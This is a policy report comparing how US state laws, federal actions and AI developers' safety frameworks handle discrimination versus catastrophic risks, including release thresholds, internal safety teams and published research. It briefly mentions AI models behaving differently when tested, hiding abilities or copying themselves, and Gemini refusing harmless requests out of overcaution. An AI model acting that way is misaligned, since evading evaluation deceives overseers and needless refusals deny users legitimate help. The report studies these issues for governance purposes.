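Colorado's 2024 law did not mention weapons, but it relied on NIST's combined framework in two places. An employer's risk management program had to be reasonable in light of the "latest version" of the framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, or something comparable. Any company that the attorney general sued could defend itself by showing that it had found and fixed the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review. It also had to show that it otherwise complied with both the latest version of NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with another recognized framework at least as strict as the Colorado law.

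Colorado's defense referred to the "latest version" of the NIST framework, so if NIST had removed bias from it, the change would have applied automatically, without a vote in Colorado. Only *other* frameworks had to be at least as strict as the state law, so a company could have met the NIST part of the defense with a document that no longer covered discrimination. It would still have needed to find and fix the violation and comply with the international standard. The duty of reasonable care, which was in the law itself, would also have remained, so a federal edit could have weakened the defense's standard for good practice without making discrimination legal.

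Colorado's replacement law does not mention NIST, but the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act does. The Texas law, in force since January 2026, bans developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company can avoid liability if it discovers a violation through an internal review and "substantially complies" with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework.

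Texas lawmakers attached a legal benefit to all twelve of NIST's risks, including CBRN, in a law that imposes no duties concerning frontier models. It is unclear what counts as substantial compliance with 212 optional suggestions. A bank accused of discriminating with a lending tool could argue that it did not need to follow the advice on weapons, because NIST lets each company choose which actions are relevant. The same argument could excuse a company that had ignored some of the advice on bias.

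If NIST removed bias from the profile, a company could keep this protection with an internal process that never looked for discrimination. Texas would still ban intentional discrimination, but a disparate impact alone does not prove intent there. Bias testing is most useful for finding unintentional discrimination, so Texas companies already have less reason to do it than Colorado companies would have had. The risk is small for now because the federal instruction to revise NIST's work refers to the parent framework, which Colorado cited, not the profile that Texas cites.

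SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate "national standards", but these requirements do not name NIST. A developer could cite NIST's Generative AI Profile and use only its advice on weapons and security, since the framework needs to cover only catastrophic risks.

### The federal order against state laws

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order intended to limit state regulation of AI. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court, directed the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones, and put some federal broadband money at risk for states that kept them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the order's effect depended on lawsuits, funding and possible action by Congress.

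The law firm Alston & Bird noted that the White House order singled out Colorado's act. The White House argued that a ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. This can happen in principle. If two groups of borrowers repay loans at different rates, a lender could equalize its approvals only by ignoring some of that difference. But Colorado banned only *unlawful* impact, and a company can usually defend an unequal impact by showing that its criteria are relevant and necessary. Correcting a tool that underrates qualified applicants would make its results more accurate.

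The order did not name California's SB 53, but it also directed the Commerce Department to look for laws that might force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and most of what SB 53 requires is disclosure. In the xAI case, however, the Justice Department challenged the discrimination law.

The order added to existing pressure on Colorado. Polis had asked for changes 19 months earlier, and the legislature had already postponed the law once. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes the federal campaign and the EU's decision to delay parts of the AI Act as signs of wider concern about overregulation.

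### Which bills survived

At first sight, catastrophic risk has been the easier subject for state lawmakers. The record is less one-sided once it includes the bills that failed:

| Bill | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Discrimination | Passed in 2024, delayed in 2025, replaced in 2026 |
| Illinois HB 3773 | Discrimination at work | Passed in 2024, in force since January 2026 |
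| California SB 1047 | Catastrophic risk | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| Virginia HB 2094 | Discrimination | Vetoed in March 2025 |
| Texas HB 149 | Intentional discrimination and other misuse | Passed in 2025 after lawmakers dropped broader duties |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Passed in 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | Passed in 2025, narrowed in 2026 |

California's SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, he objected that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering whether people used them in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. Colorado had passed a law that regulated AI by its use, almost exactly as Newsom described, but that law did not last.

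SB 53 dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models but kept the transparency requirements. Its sponsors included the AI safety groups Encode and the Secure AI Project, according to the California Legislature. Anthropic endorsed the bill, but shortly before the final vote, a California State Assembly analysis still listed the trade group TechNet as opposed unless lawmakers amended it.

New York also weakened its bill. The version that passed in June 2025 prohibited releases that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Lawmakers agreed to rewrite it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*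 reports that the rewrite cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The rewrite also strengthened the law by counting harm to more than 50 people, whereas the original bill counted only harm to at least 100, as TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* explains.

In both fields, lawmakers gave up the duties that could have stopped or delayed a product and kept the duties to disclose. A bill's strictness seems to explain its fate at least as much as its subject does. The number of companies covered probably matters too. SB 53's full duties apply to a handful of rich developers, several of which had already published frameworks like the ones it requires. Colorado's applied to thousands of employers, lenders and landlords, who had to set up new procedures and could complain to their own representatives. Illinois's law, which covers only employers and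 adds AI to an existing civil-rights law, is still in force.

xAI's behavior fits the idea that companies find frontier rules easier to accept, since it signed only the safety chapter of the EU code and then sued over Colorado's discrimination law. But it is one company, and a company may object to a vague definition without objecting to the goal.

Seven bills from six states cannot show whether separating the two agendas helped either of them. No state passed a combined law in these years for comparison, and the bills differ in their strictness, their sponsors and the number of businesses they affect. Separation let California adopt a frontier law without first settling what counts as discrimination. It also meant that safety groups had no stake in defending Colorado's law against the technology industry and the federal government. Nobody knows whether those groups would have defended a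 combined bill, or whether such a bill would have united the opponents of both halves.

Better evidence about enforcement should be available soon. California's emergency services office must publish annual summaries of serious incidents starting in January 2027. New York's new office must do the same starting in January 2028, when Colorado's attorney general must also begin reporting how many companies have been sued and how many have been given time to fix a violation.

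## Which risks can stop a release under companies' own safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a company's published set of rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Many AI developers had one before California required it. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, but none sets one for discrimination. NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks do cover discrimination, and under NVIDIA's it could in principle delay a release.

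### From a listed risk to a delayed release

A frontier safety framework mainly sets out when a company should add safeguards or hold a model back. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all four companies, describes two successive thresholds in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The first identifies an ability that could enable extreme harm if the company released the model without extra safeguards. The second determines whether the safeguards are good enough for the company to go ahead.

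Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which the company rewrote in April 2026, gives enough detail to follow the process for hacking:

1. **Risk:** Meta names a catastrophic outcome, such as AI that finds and exploits serious flaws in popular software and causes mass casualties or huge financial losses.
2. **First test:** The model attempts simple hacking puzzles. If it has at least a 75% chance of solving them within ten tries, in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high" risk and does not deploy it.
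3. **Harder test:** The model attempts realistic attacks, such as breaking into a company-sized network without setting off an alert. Reliable success confirms the rating.
4. **Safeguards:** Meta can deploy the model only after showing that its safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate".

Meta also gives an example of adequate safeguards, in which a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a test of questions whose answers could help someone develop a biological weapon. The requirement drops to 40% when testers use typical tricks to get around the safeguards, so a model could meet this part of the standard while answering more than half of those questions unsafely. Meta says it may demand more of riskier models. Still, a company can take a trigger seriously and do everything it promised, yet release a model that is fairly easy to misuse.

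In practice, a trigger is more likely to delay a release than to prevent it. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing to release (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results. OpenAI has since released models under the Astra name.

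### Triggers at four leading developers

The table compares the risks for which the four companies have set thresholds. It uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Meta's 2026 framework, and Bengio and colleagues' summary of the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) added another set of capability levels in some areas.

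| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI that automates AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | As part of loss of control |
| Misaligned AI or loss of control | Yes, but mainly a duty to report | Under study | Yes | Yes |
| Large-scale manipulation | No | Dropped in 2025 | Yes | No |
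| Discrimination | No | No | No | No |

Bengio and colleagues found that most companies' safety frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced hacking, and advanced autonomous behavior. A minority add other risks, such as unlawful discrimination at scale or child sexual exploitation.

Companies can also take a risk off the list. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped testing specifically for how persuasive its models were, although recent ones had already reached "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI has since signed the EU code, so it must assess harmful manipulation anyway. OpenAI's April update also put self-copying and the hiding of abilities into "research categories". The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes these as risks the company does not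 yet understand or measure well enough to manage like the others.

A "yes" in the table also means different things at different companies. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

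Anthropic now commits to delay in only two situations, both involving models that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors but cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all competitors with such models can make that argument and Anthropic's protections are weaker than theirs. Anthropic still promises to maintain its current safeguards against weapons misuse. Anthropic (2026) has also clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, though this is much weaker than a commitment to pause.

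Meta's wording has softened too. Bengio and colleagues summarized its earlier rules as "do not release" for high-risk models and "stop development" for critical ones. Meta now labels the same levels "deploy with mitigations" and "develop with mitigations". The practical difference may be small, since Meta still can't release a high-risk model until its safeguards pass. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis of the 2025 version, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified which safeguards would be enough to continue developing a "critical" model.

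### NVIDIA's approval ladder

NVIDIA, the chipmaker, also develops AI models. Its framework covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, manipulation and "unlawful discrimination at scale". NVIDIA gives each model a risk score from MR1 to MR5, and a higher score means that someone more senior has to approve it. Bengio and colleagues describe the steps:

| Score | What NVIDIA requires |
|---|---|
| MR1 or MR2 | Engineers document the test results |
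| MR3 | Engineers also document the safeguards, with periodic reviews |
| MR4 | A detailed risk assessment and approval from the head of the business unit |
| MR5 | A detailed risk assessment and approval from an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee |

Discrimination can stop a release at MR4 or MR5, because both levels require an approval that can be refused. The decision at MR4 belongs to an executive who may be responsible for the product's sales. The MR5 ethics committee is better placed to refuse, although it is independent only of the engineers and is still part of NVIDIA.

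Suppose NVIDIA finds that a model unfairly rejects 4% of qualified applicants from one ethnic group. If the model scores MR5, the committee has to decide whether that is acceptable. If it scores MR3, engineers document the finding and their response, and nobody senior has to approve the release. The outcome depends almost entirely on the score, but the published summary of the ladder does not tie any score to a particular gap between groups. Meta's threshold for hacking puzzles is much more definite, at 75%.

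### Cohere's ratings by use

Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, divides risks into malicious use and harm in ordinary use. The first group includes malware and child sexual exploitation. The second includes insecure code and outputs that lead to illegal discrimination. The second group is unusual for a frontier framework because it covers harm even when nobody intends it.

Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of each harm from low to very high, in the context where the model is used. The same model could therefore get a high rating for discrimination when one customer uses it to rank job applicants and a low one when another uses it to summarize meetings. Some safeguards apply to every system, and the rest depend on what the customer is building.

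That is a sensible way to assess bias, but it is unlikely to stop a release. Bengio and colleagues list a risk level at which several other companies must withhold a model, but they list none for Cohere. A very high rating for discrimination would call for more safeguards in that customer's product, and the model itself could stay on sale.

Cohere's framework is also no more complete than the others. Cohere excludes radiological and nuclear risks, and the risk of AI acting autonomously or copying itself, because it considers the research on them too immature. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) quotes the company's complaint that such studies often lack "clear theoretical threat models". NIST left out loss of control for much the same reason.

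### How companies choose which risks to include

Meta includes a risk in its framework only if it passes four tests. A biological attack passes them fairly easily, while a biased hiring model has trouble with at least two:

| Meta's test | Biological attack with AI help | Biased hiring model |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible:** Meta can trace a path to the harm and simulate it | Yes, using harmless stand-in tasks | Yes, and cheaply |
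| **Catastrophic:** the harm is large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible | Yes | Large-scale, but probably not devastating in Meta's sense |
| **Net new:** nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost without general-purpose AI | Probably, if the attacker is a novice | Doubtful, since employers discriminated long before AI |
| **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the effects are immediate or nobody can feasibly undo them | Yes | Mostly no, since the harm builds up slowly and is partly correctable |

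Meta says that harms that unfold gradually or can be partly fixed "remain serious" and that its other safety processes deal with them. OpenAI requires a risk to pass all five of its tests. These are close to Meta's but also require that the risk be measurable, a requirement that bias would meet more easily than loss of control would.

The Frontier Model Forum gives similar criteria. It also argues that governments generally agree a biological attack would be terrible, but views of other AI risks can vary between societies, which makes it harder to set a single technical threshold for them. The disagreement NIST noted about when a disparity counts as harm gives this argument some support. NVIDIA partly avoids the problem by covering only unlawful discrimination, though the law also varies from country to country.

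Companies also want to concentrate their effort. Meta writes that its approach "directs efforts toward the highest-priority risks" while still allowing it to examine "less substantiated" ones. The Frontier Model Forum likewise warns developers against becoming "overly speculative" and argues that sorting risks by severity lets a company allocate resources in proportion. This is a good reason not to write detailed rules for every imaginable catastrophe, but a poor one for leaving out discrimination, which researchers have documented far more thoroughly than loss of control. A company that omits bias has to justify the choice on the other tests, by arguing that bias is less severe, less new and easier to reverse.

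Those tests are flexible enough to include harms that reach people one at a time. One of Meta's catastrophic outcomes is large-scale fraud, in which AI runs tens of thousands of fake accounts and cheats people out of their savings. The victims would lose their money separately, over weeks or months, much as rejected applicants lose out on jobs. Meta counts the fraud because automation would make it far cheaper.

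Meta also adapted its method for loss of control. It concedes that many of the eventual harms "may not be reasonably foreseeable", so it looks for earlier failures, such as a model behaving differently when it detects that it is being tested. A company could make a similar adjustment to set a trigger for discrimination. It might choose an extreme case of the "algorithmic monocultures" in NIST's profile, in which one model causes most of a country's large employers to reject the same people. That outcome would arguably be new, since no prejudiced recruiter could have caused it alone. Whether it is bad enough to belong beside a biological attack is a value judgment that Meta's tests cannot settle.

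### Whether the bias is in the model or its use

A more practical argument for leaving bias out, also made in the debate over the EU code, is that discrimination depends on how people use a model. If a model tends to associate certain names with low-paid work, that matters a great deal in a hiring tool but hardly at all in a program that fixes spreadsheets.

Researchers who worry most about discrimination accept much of this. In *Whose Safety?*, a paper on racism and AI safety, Silva (2026) writes that AI ethics starts from the premise that harms come from how people build and use systems, "not from the model alone". Cohere's ratings follow the same logic.

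But weapons risks depend on circumstances too. A model that explains how to grow a virus is much more dangerous if the person asking has a laboratory. Meta accounts for this by testing each model for the kind of release it plans, and it may consider whether an attacker could get the necessary materials and equipment. A developer could do the same for bias, setting a strict threshold for a model it markets to recruiters and none for a spreadsheet assistant. The argument that bias depends on use is therefore a better reason to narrow the triggers for discrimination than to have none. The argument is weakest when a developer sells its own hiring tool, because the developer then knows exactly what the model is for.

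### What changes without a trigger

Silva objects that most frameworks have no threshold that activates safeguards when a model performs worse for one racial group or puts Black users at a disadvantage in housing, jobs or criminal justice. Silva describes these harms as "architecturally absent" from the rules that determine when a company must act. On this view, no bias test result, however bad, would trigger safeguards under those frameworks.

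The criticism is accurate about the frameworks, but companies have other rules. The Frontier Model Forum says many developers have broader policies for the remaining risks. Anthropic refers readers to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. Under Microsoft's framework, low- and medium-risk models must follow its separate Responsible AI program to go ahead. Meta says its final deployment decisions may also consider factors outside the framework. Its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes testing the Muse Spark model for ideological balance, which is not one of the framework's three areas. So a company might well delay a biased model.

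When a model crosses a threshold for weapons, the people who want to release it must show that the safeguards work. But if a fairness researcher finds a large gap between groups in the week before a launch, and no rule sets a limit on such gaps, the researcher has to convince managers to wait. The managers may agree, but they can also decide that the gap is tolerable without breaking any commitment in the company's framework, and outsiders would have no published standard to hold them to.

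This advantage of triggers is smaller than it was in 2023, because companies have made some of their promises more conditional. A discrimination threshold modeled on Anthropic's current policy might not oblige the company to delay anything, but it would still give employees and the public an agreed level of bias to refer to.

### How evaluators scored the choice of risks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk organization, scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One of the evaluation's four parts, risk identification, covers how a company chooses which risks to include, looks for new ones and works out how each could lead to harm.

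The median score for risk identification was 16%. OpenAI scored highest with 32%, followed by Anthropic with 26%, while Cohere, Microsoft and Naver, a South Korean technology company, each scored 7%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 47%, so higher scores were possible.

Companies did especially badly at explaining why they had excluded some risks. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, scored above 10% on this measure. OpenAI and Meta had published their criteria for including a risk, but neither explained why the excluded risks didn't meet them. The evaluators also found almost no commitment to searching for kinds of risk that nobody had listed yet, and no company scored above 10% on that measure.

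The two companies that cover discrimination both scored below the median, NVIDIA with 14% and Cohere with 7%. Adding a risk to a framework evidently takes less work than analyzing it. But the companies also received little credit for adding discrimination, because the evaluators suggested covering four other areas: hacking, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. A company could apparently do well on coverage without mentioning bias.

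The scores are also limited because Stelling and colleagues graded what companies had written, which may be better or worse than what they do, against a deliberately ambitious benchmark. The evaluators also disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. Anthropic and Meta have since rewritten their frameworks, and Meta now gives a general reason for leaving out gradual harms. A company could easily give a fuller explanation by publishing a page on why discrimination fails each of its tests, which would give critics specific reasoning to dispute.

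## Responsible-AI teams and frontier safety teams inside developers

A threshold can delay a release only if someone runs the test and someone has the authority to block the release. Large developers usually assign bias and catastrophic risk to different specialists, though Microsoft handles both in one program. Since 2018, companies have created, merged and closed teams in both areas, and they rarely disclose how many people work in either.

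| Company | Who handles bias | Who handles catastrophic risk | Who can delay a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Office of Responsible AI and staff in product teams | The same program, with specialist testers | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates |
| Google | Responsibility staff and product reviewers | Responsibility staff and AGI safety researchers | One forum for models, other reviewers for products |
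| OpenAI | No team named in its safety framework | Preparedness team and Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate, and a board committee |
| Anthropic | Societal Impacts and Safeguards teams | Frontier Red Team and alignment researchers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Meta | No central team since 2023 | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | A leadership team |

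The last three rows rely partly on documents from 2024 and 2025, and the companies may have changed their arrangements since.

### Microsoft's single program

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* describes a Responsible AI Council that meets every quarter and is led by Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer and head of AI. Senior staff also report regularly to a committee of the board. Microsoft recently rewrote its internal rules to put the weapons requirements for frontier models in the same standard as its other requirements.

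Microsoft still reviews hiring tools and powerful new models through different processes. A hiring tool goes to the Office of Responsible AI as one of the "sensitive uses" in Microsoft's G7 report. The office handled more than 450 such cases in the year to June 2026. Microsoft doesn't separate approvals from refusals in that figure, so outsiders can't tell how often reviews cause delays.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) gives the final decision on the most capable models to the executives responsible for AI governance. Staff must show them that the tracked risks are low or medium and that the model's benefits outweigh "any residual risk". The framework lists bias as an example of a residual risk that a model's documentation should explain to developers who build products with it. The executives could therefore weigh bias before a release, but the framework doesn't require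 anyone to give them results from bias tests.

Microsoft reported in 2024 that more than 400 people worked on responsible AI, over half of them full time. It did not say how many worked on bias and how many on weapons risks.

### Google's two approvals

Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves new models, while other reviewers examine the products that Google builds with them, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). This division makes sense for a company with hundreds of products, but a stereotype that starts in the model could pass both reviews if the forum considers it a product problem and the product reviewers assume that the model's developers have dealt with it.

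Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, a web page from before the company's 2026 reorganization, describes two more bodies. The Responsibility and Safety Council checks projects against Google's AI principles, which cover a broad range of harms. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. The two councils work closely together, but the page doesn't describe what happens if they disagree.

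It is also unclear who can refuse a release on safety grounds. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function". This function is probably the Launch Review forum, but the framework's governance section names no committee or job title. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls that section "thin".

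According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu took over Google DeepMind from Demis Hassabis in August 2026 and now reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that a responsibility team of roughly 90 people would move in early September from DeepMind to global affairs, which also runs Google's lobbying and public policy.

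That team tests models for CBRN risks and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users, so it already combined catastrophic risk with at least one present harm. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, says staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and limit their view of Gemini's development. The move does free testers from answering to the people who build the models, but they now answer to a division that has to defend Google in public. If they also hear about a model late, they have less chance of changing it.

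### OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's arrangements are the clearest for catastrophic risk. Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews test results and makes a recommendation, then the chief executive or a delegate decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions and has had the authority to delay a release since September 2024. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee's work goes well beyond existential risks and includes effects on users' mental health. The committee could presumably consider discrimination too, but the framework doesn't require anyone to report on it.

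At Anthropic, the October 2024 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy gave release decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to inform the board. The Frontier Red Team tests models for dangerous abilities, while the Societal Impacts team studies how models affect people, including through discrimination. In late 2025, Fortune reported that the Frontier Red Team had about 15 people, and The Verge reported that the Societal Impacts team had nine, in a company of more than 2,000. Neither figure includes everyone who works on these subjects. In March 2026, Anthropic moved both teams into a new Anthropic Institute under co-founder Jack Clark, but it has not given the institute the power to stop a release.

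Meta has had no central responsible-AI team since November 2023. Its 2025 framework for catastrophic risks gave the release decision to an unnamed "leadership team", which could approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Other risks go through Meta's product reviews. NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, including some on AI safety. Meta replied that people would still review new and complex issues.

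### Teams opened, merged and closed

| Date | Change | Main concern | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Google creates its Responsible Innovation team | Present harms | About 30 by 2024 |
| February 2021 | Google puts its Ethical AI team under a new head | Present harms | Unknown |
| March 2023 | Microsoft lays off its ethics and society team | Present harms | About 7, down from 30 |
| July 2023 | OpenAI creates its Superalignment team | Loss of control | Unknown |
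| November 2023 | Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team | Present harms | Unknown |
| January 2024 | Google splits its Responsible Innovation team | Present harms | About 30 |
| April 2024 | Google moves responsible-AI researchers to DeepMind | Both | Unknown |
| May 2024 | OpenAI closes Superalignment | Loss of control | Unknown |
| October 2024 | OpenAI closes its AGI Readiness team | Preparing for advanced AI | Unknown |
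| February 2026 | OpenAI closes its Mission Alignment team | Long-term effects of AI | 6 or 7 |
| March 2026 | Anthropic combines two teams in its new institute | Both | About 24 in late 2025 |
| September 2026 | Google moves a DeepMind team to global affairs | Both | About 90 |

Google's Responsible Innovation team checked products for fairness and included experts in human rights and racial justice, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. It sometimes blocked projects, and it stopped the release of AI image generators, according to Wired's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. Best of AI's *Google splits up its responsible AI team* reports that the team carried out more than 500 reviews in the year before Google split it up. About 90% of its members moved to the trust and safety department, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible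 AI innovation team*.

Three months later, Google moved its responsible-AI researchers to DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built", as Pichai wrote in *Building for our AI future*. The 2026 transfer to global affairs went in the opposite direction. Each move has a plausible rationale, but frequent moves are themselves disruptive, because reviewers need to know which engineers to contact and need those engineers to respond.

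Google reorganized its Ethical AI team after the acrimonious departure of Timnit Gebru, one of the team's leaders. The new head, Marian Croak, acknowledged the disagreements in the field, asking, "Whose definition of fairness, or safety, are we going to use?" (Fortune, 2021).

The closures affected both responsible-AI and frontier safety teams, so they don't show that one side simply took the other's resources. Microsoft, Meta and Google broke up teams that worked on present harms, while all three OpenAI closures affected people who worked on the risks of more advanced AI. OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, but Fortune later reported that the team never received it. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, complained publicly as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Both kinds of team seem to have lost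 influence when they competed with product launches.

Closing a team doesn't necessarily end its work. Meta said most of its Responsible AI staff would join the group developing generative AI, where they might catch problems earlier. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI when it closed its ethics and society team, but former members of that team told the newsletter Platformer that their job had been to turn the office's principles into product designs. To judge such changes, readers need to know whether anyone still has the time to test for bias and the standing to object, but companies rarely disclose this in their announcements.

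### A bias fix that caused another failure

Separate teams let people specialize, but a fix for one risk can make another worse without anyone having the job of noticing.

In a well-known example, Google tuned its Gemini app to show a range of people in generated pictures, to counter the usual stereotypes. In February 2024, users who asked for German soldiers from 1943 got pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Three weeks after the feature's launch, Google stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people. It began to restore this ability for some paying users that August.

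Prabhakar Raghavan, the Google executive responsible for the product, said the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. The new version would probably have scored better on a fairness test that asked for pictures of doctors and judges, so finding these faults required testing the same version for historical accuracy and refusals too.

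The failure involved bias and accuracy, not weapons, so it is only indirect evidence about the split between responsible-AI and frontier safety teams. It shows that bias problems can lead a developer to halt a product without a written trigger, at least when the images are embarrassing enough. A hiring model that quietly ranks one group lower would not attract the same attention.

When Microsoft tested its image generator MAI-Image-1, it found that the model might draw children when the prompt didn't ask for them, for example in a picture of people on a trampoline. Microsoft made its child-safety filter more sensitive and accepted that it would block some harmless images, which was reasonable given the harm it was trying to prevent. But if the filter mistook adults from one ethnic group for children more often, it would also block more pictures of them. Microsoft doesn't break down the wrongly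 blocked images by group, and it named violence, nudity and child safety as the model's key risks, not stereotyping.

### One release committee or several

Suppose a company adds a filter to its chatbot to block questions about growing pathogens. The filter stops 95% of dangerous questions, which meets the safety team's target, but it also refuses 1% of harmless biology questions in English and 6% in Swahili. A nursing student asking in Swahili would therefore get six times as many needless refusals as one asking in English. Both teams followed their own rules, but the fairness team tested the chatbot before the filter was added and found no serious gap at that point.

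A single release committee that saw both sets of results could ask for a test of the finished product, and might delay the launch for two weeks while engineers retrain the filter. It would also make someone accountable for the whole decision, whereas under separate approvals each team can truthfully say the problem was outside its remit.

One argument against review by a committee of senior executives is that it could not examine every product properly. Microsoft gave guidance on nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in a year, or about ten every working day. Weapons tests can also involve details that only a few people should see, so most committee members might have to vote based on a summary.

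A more serious objection is that a committee makes it easier to trade one risk for another. A biosecurity lead who can refuse a release alone can block it even if the product is popular. On a committee of nine, she needs the votes of four other members, some of whom may have sales targets. Fairness staff would face the same problem, probably with fewer allies, because a weapons risk sounds more urgent in a meeting.

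Companies can also bypass a committee. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models before release. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied this, then confirmed it.

These objections apply mainly to a committee that replaces the specialists' decisions. A company could instead let each team refuse a release within its own field, and have a small joint committee examine only the most capable models and the products that make important decisions about people. The committee could add a delay but not overrule a refusal. This would slow releases somewhat, and it would work only if the company had a fairness team with the power to refuse a release.

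## What published research and model documentation show about firms' effort

AI developers rarely publish how much they spend on each risk, so outsiders judge their effort by what they can count, mainly research papers and the system cards that accompany new models. This evidence doesn't show how a company divides its money. By early 2025 the leading companies were publishing little research on bias. In 2026, test results on hacking and biology affected how some of them released their models, but results on bias don't appear to have.

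### Substitutes for a budget

The figures companies release are too broad to show much about their effort on each risk. Microsoft's 400 responsible-AI staff work on both bias and weapons, and the OECD's summary of the G7 reports mentions spending on bias research without giving amounts.

A firm can publish more papers on one risk while spending more on another. Suppose a developer spends $3 million on one laboratory trial of whether its model helps novices grow a virus, and $300,000 on six studies of bias in hiring and lending. (These numbers are invented.) If each project produces one paper, the developer will have published six times as many papers on bias despite spending ten times as much on weapons. If it withholds the trial results because they could help an attacker, it will have published nothing on weapons.

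Companies can also keep their work on bias secret. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that a company's usage logs can reveal biased or manipulative behavior, which they call "liabilities no firm wants to advertise". A company might therefore study such logs closely without publishing anything.

Citations measure influence more than effort. Strauss and colleagues counted 17,709 citations to OpenAI's 64 papers on generative AI, slightly more than Carnegie Mellon University's 878 papers received. A single paper can also change the totals substantially. The researchers noticed that one OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations seemed to be missing from their data, and including it would have raised the company's total by nearly three quarters.

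### Companies compared with universities

Strauss and colleagues compared Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with six US universities, including MIT and Stanford. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. A model then read each title and abstract and put the paper in one of eight categories:

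- testing and evaluation;
- alignment, or making a model behave as people intend;
- risks after deployment, such as addictive or manipulative products;
- ethics and bias;
- the safety of AI agents;
- interpretability and transparency;
- policy and governance;
- privacy and security.

The researchers split the credit for each joint paper among its authors to avoid counting it twice. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, it counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

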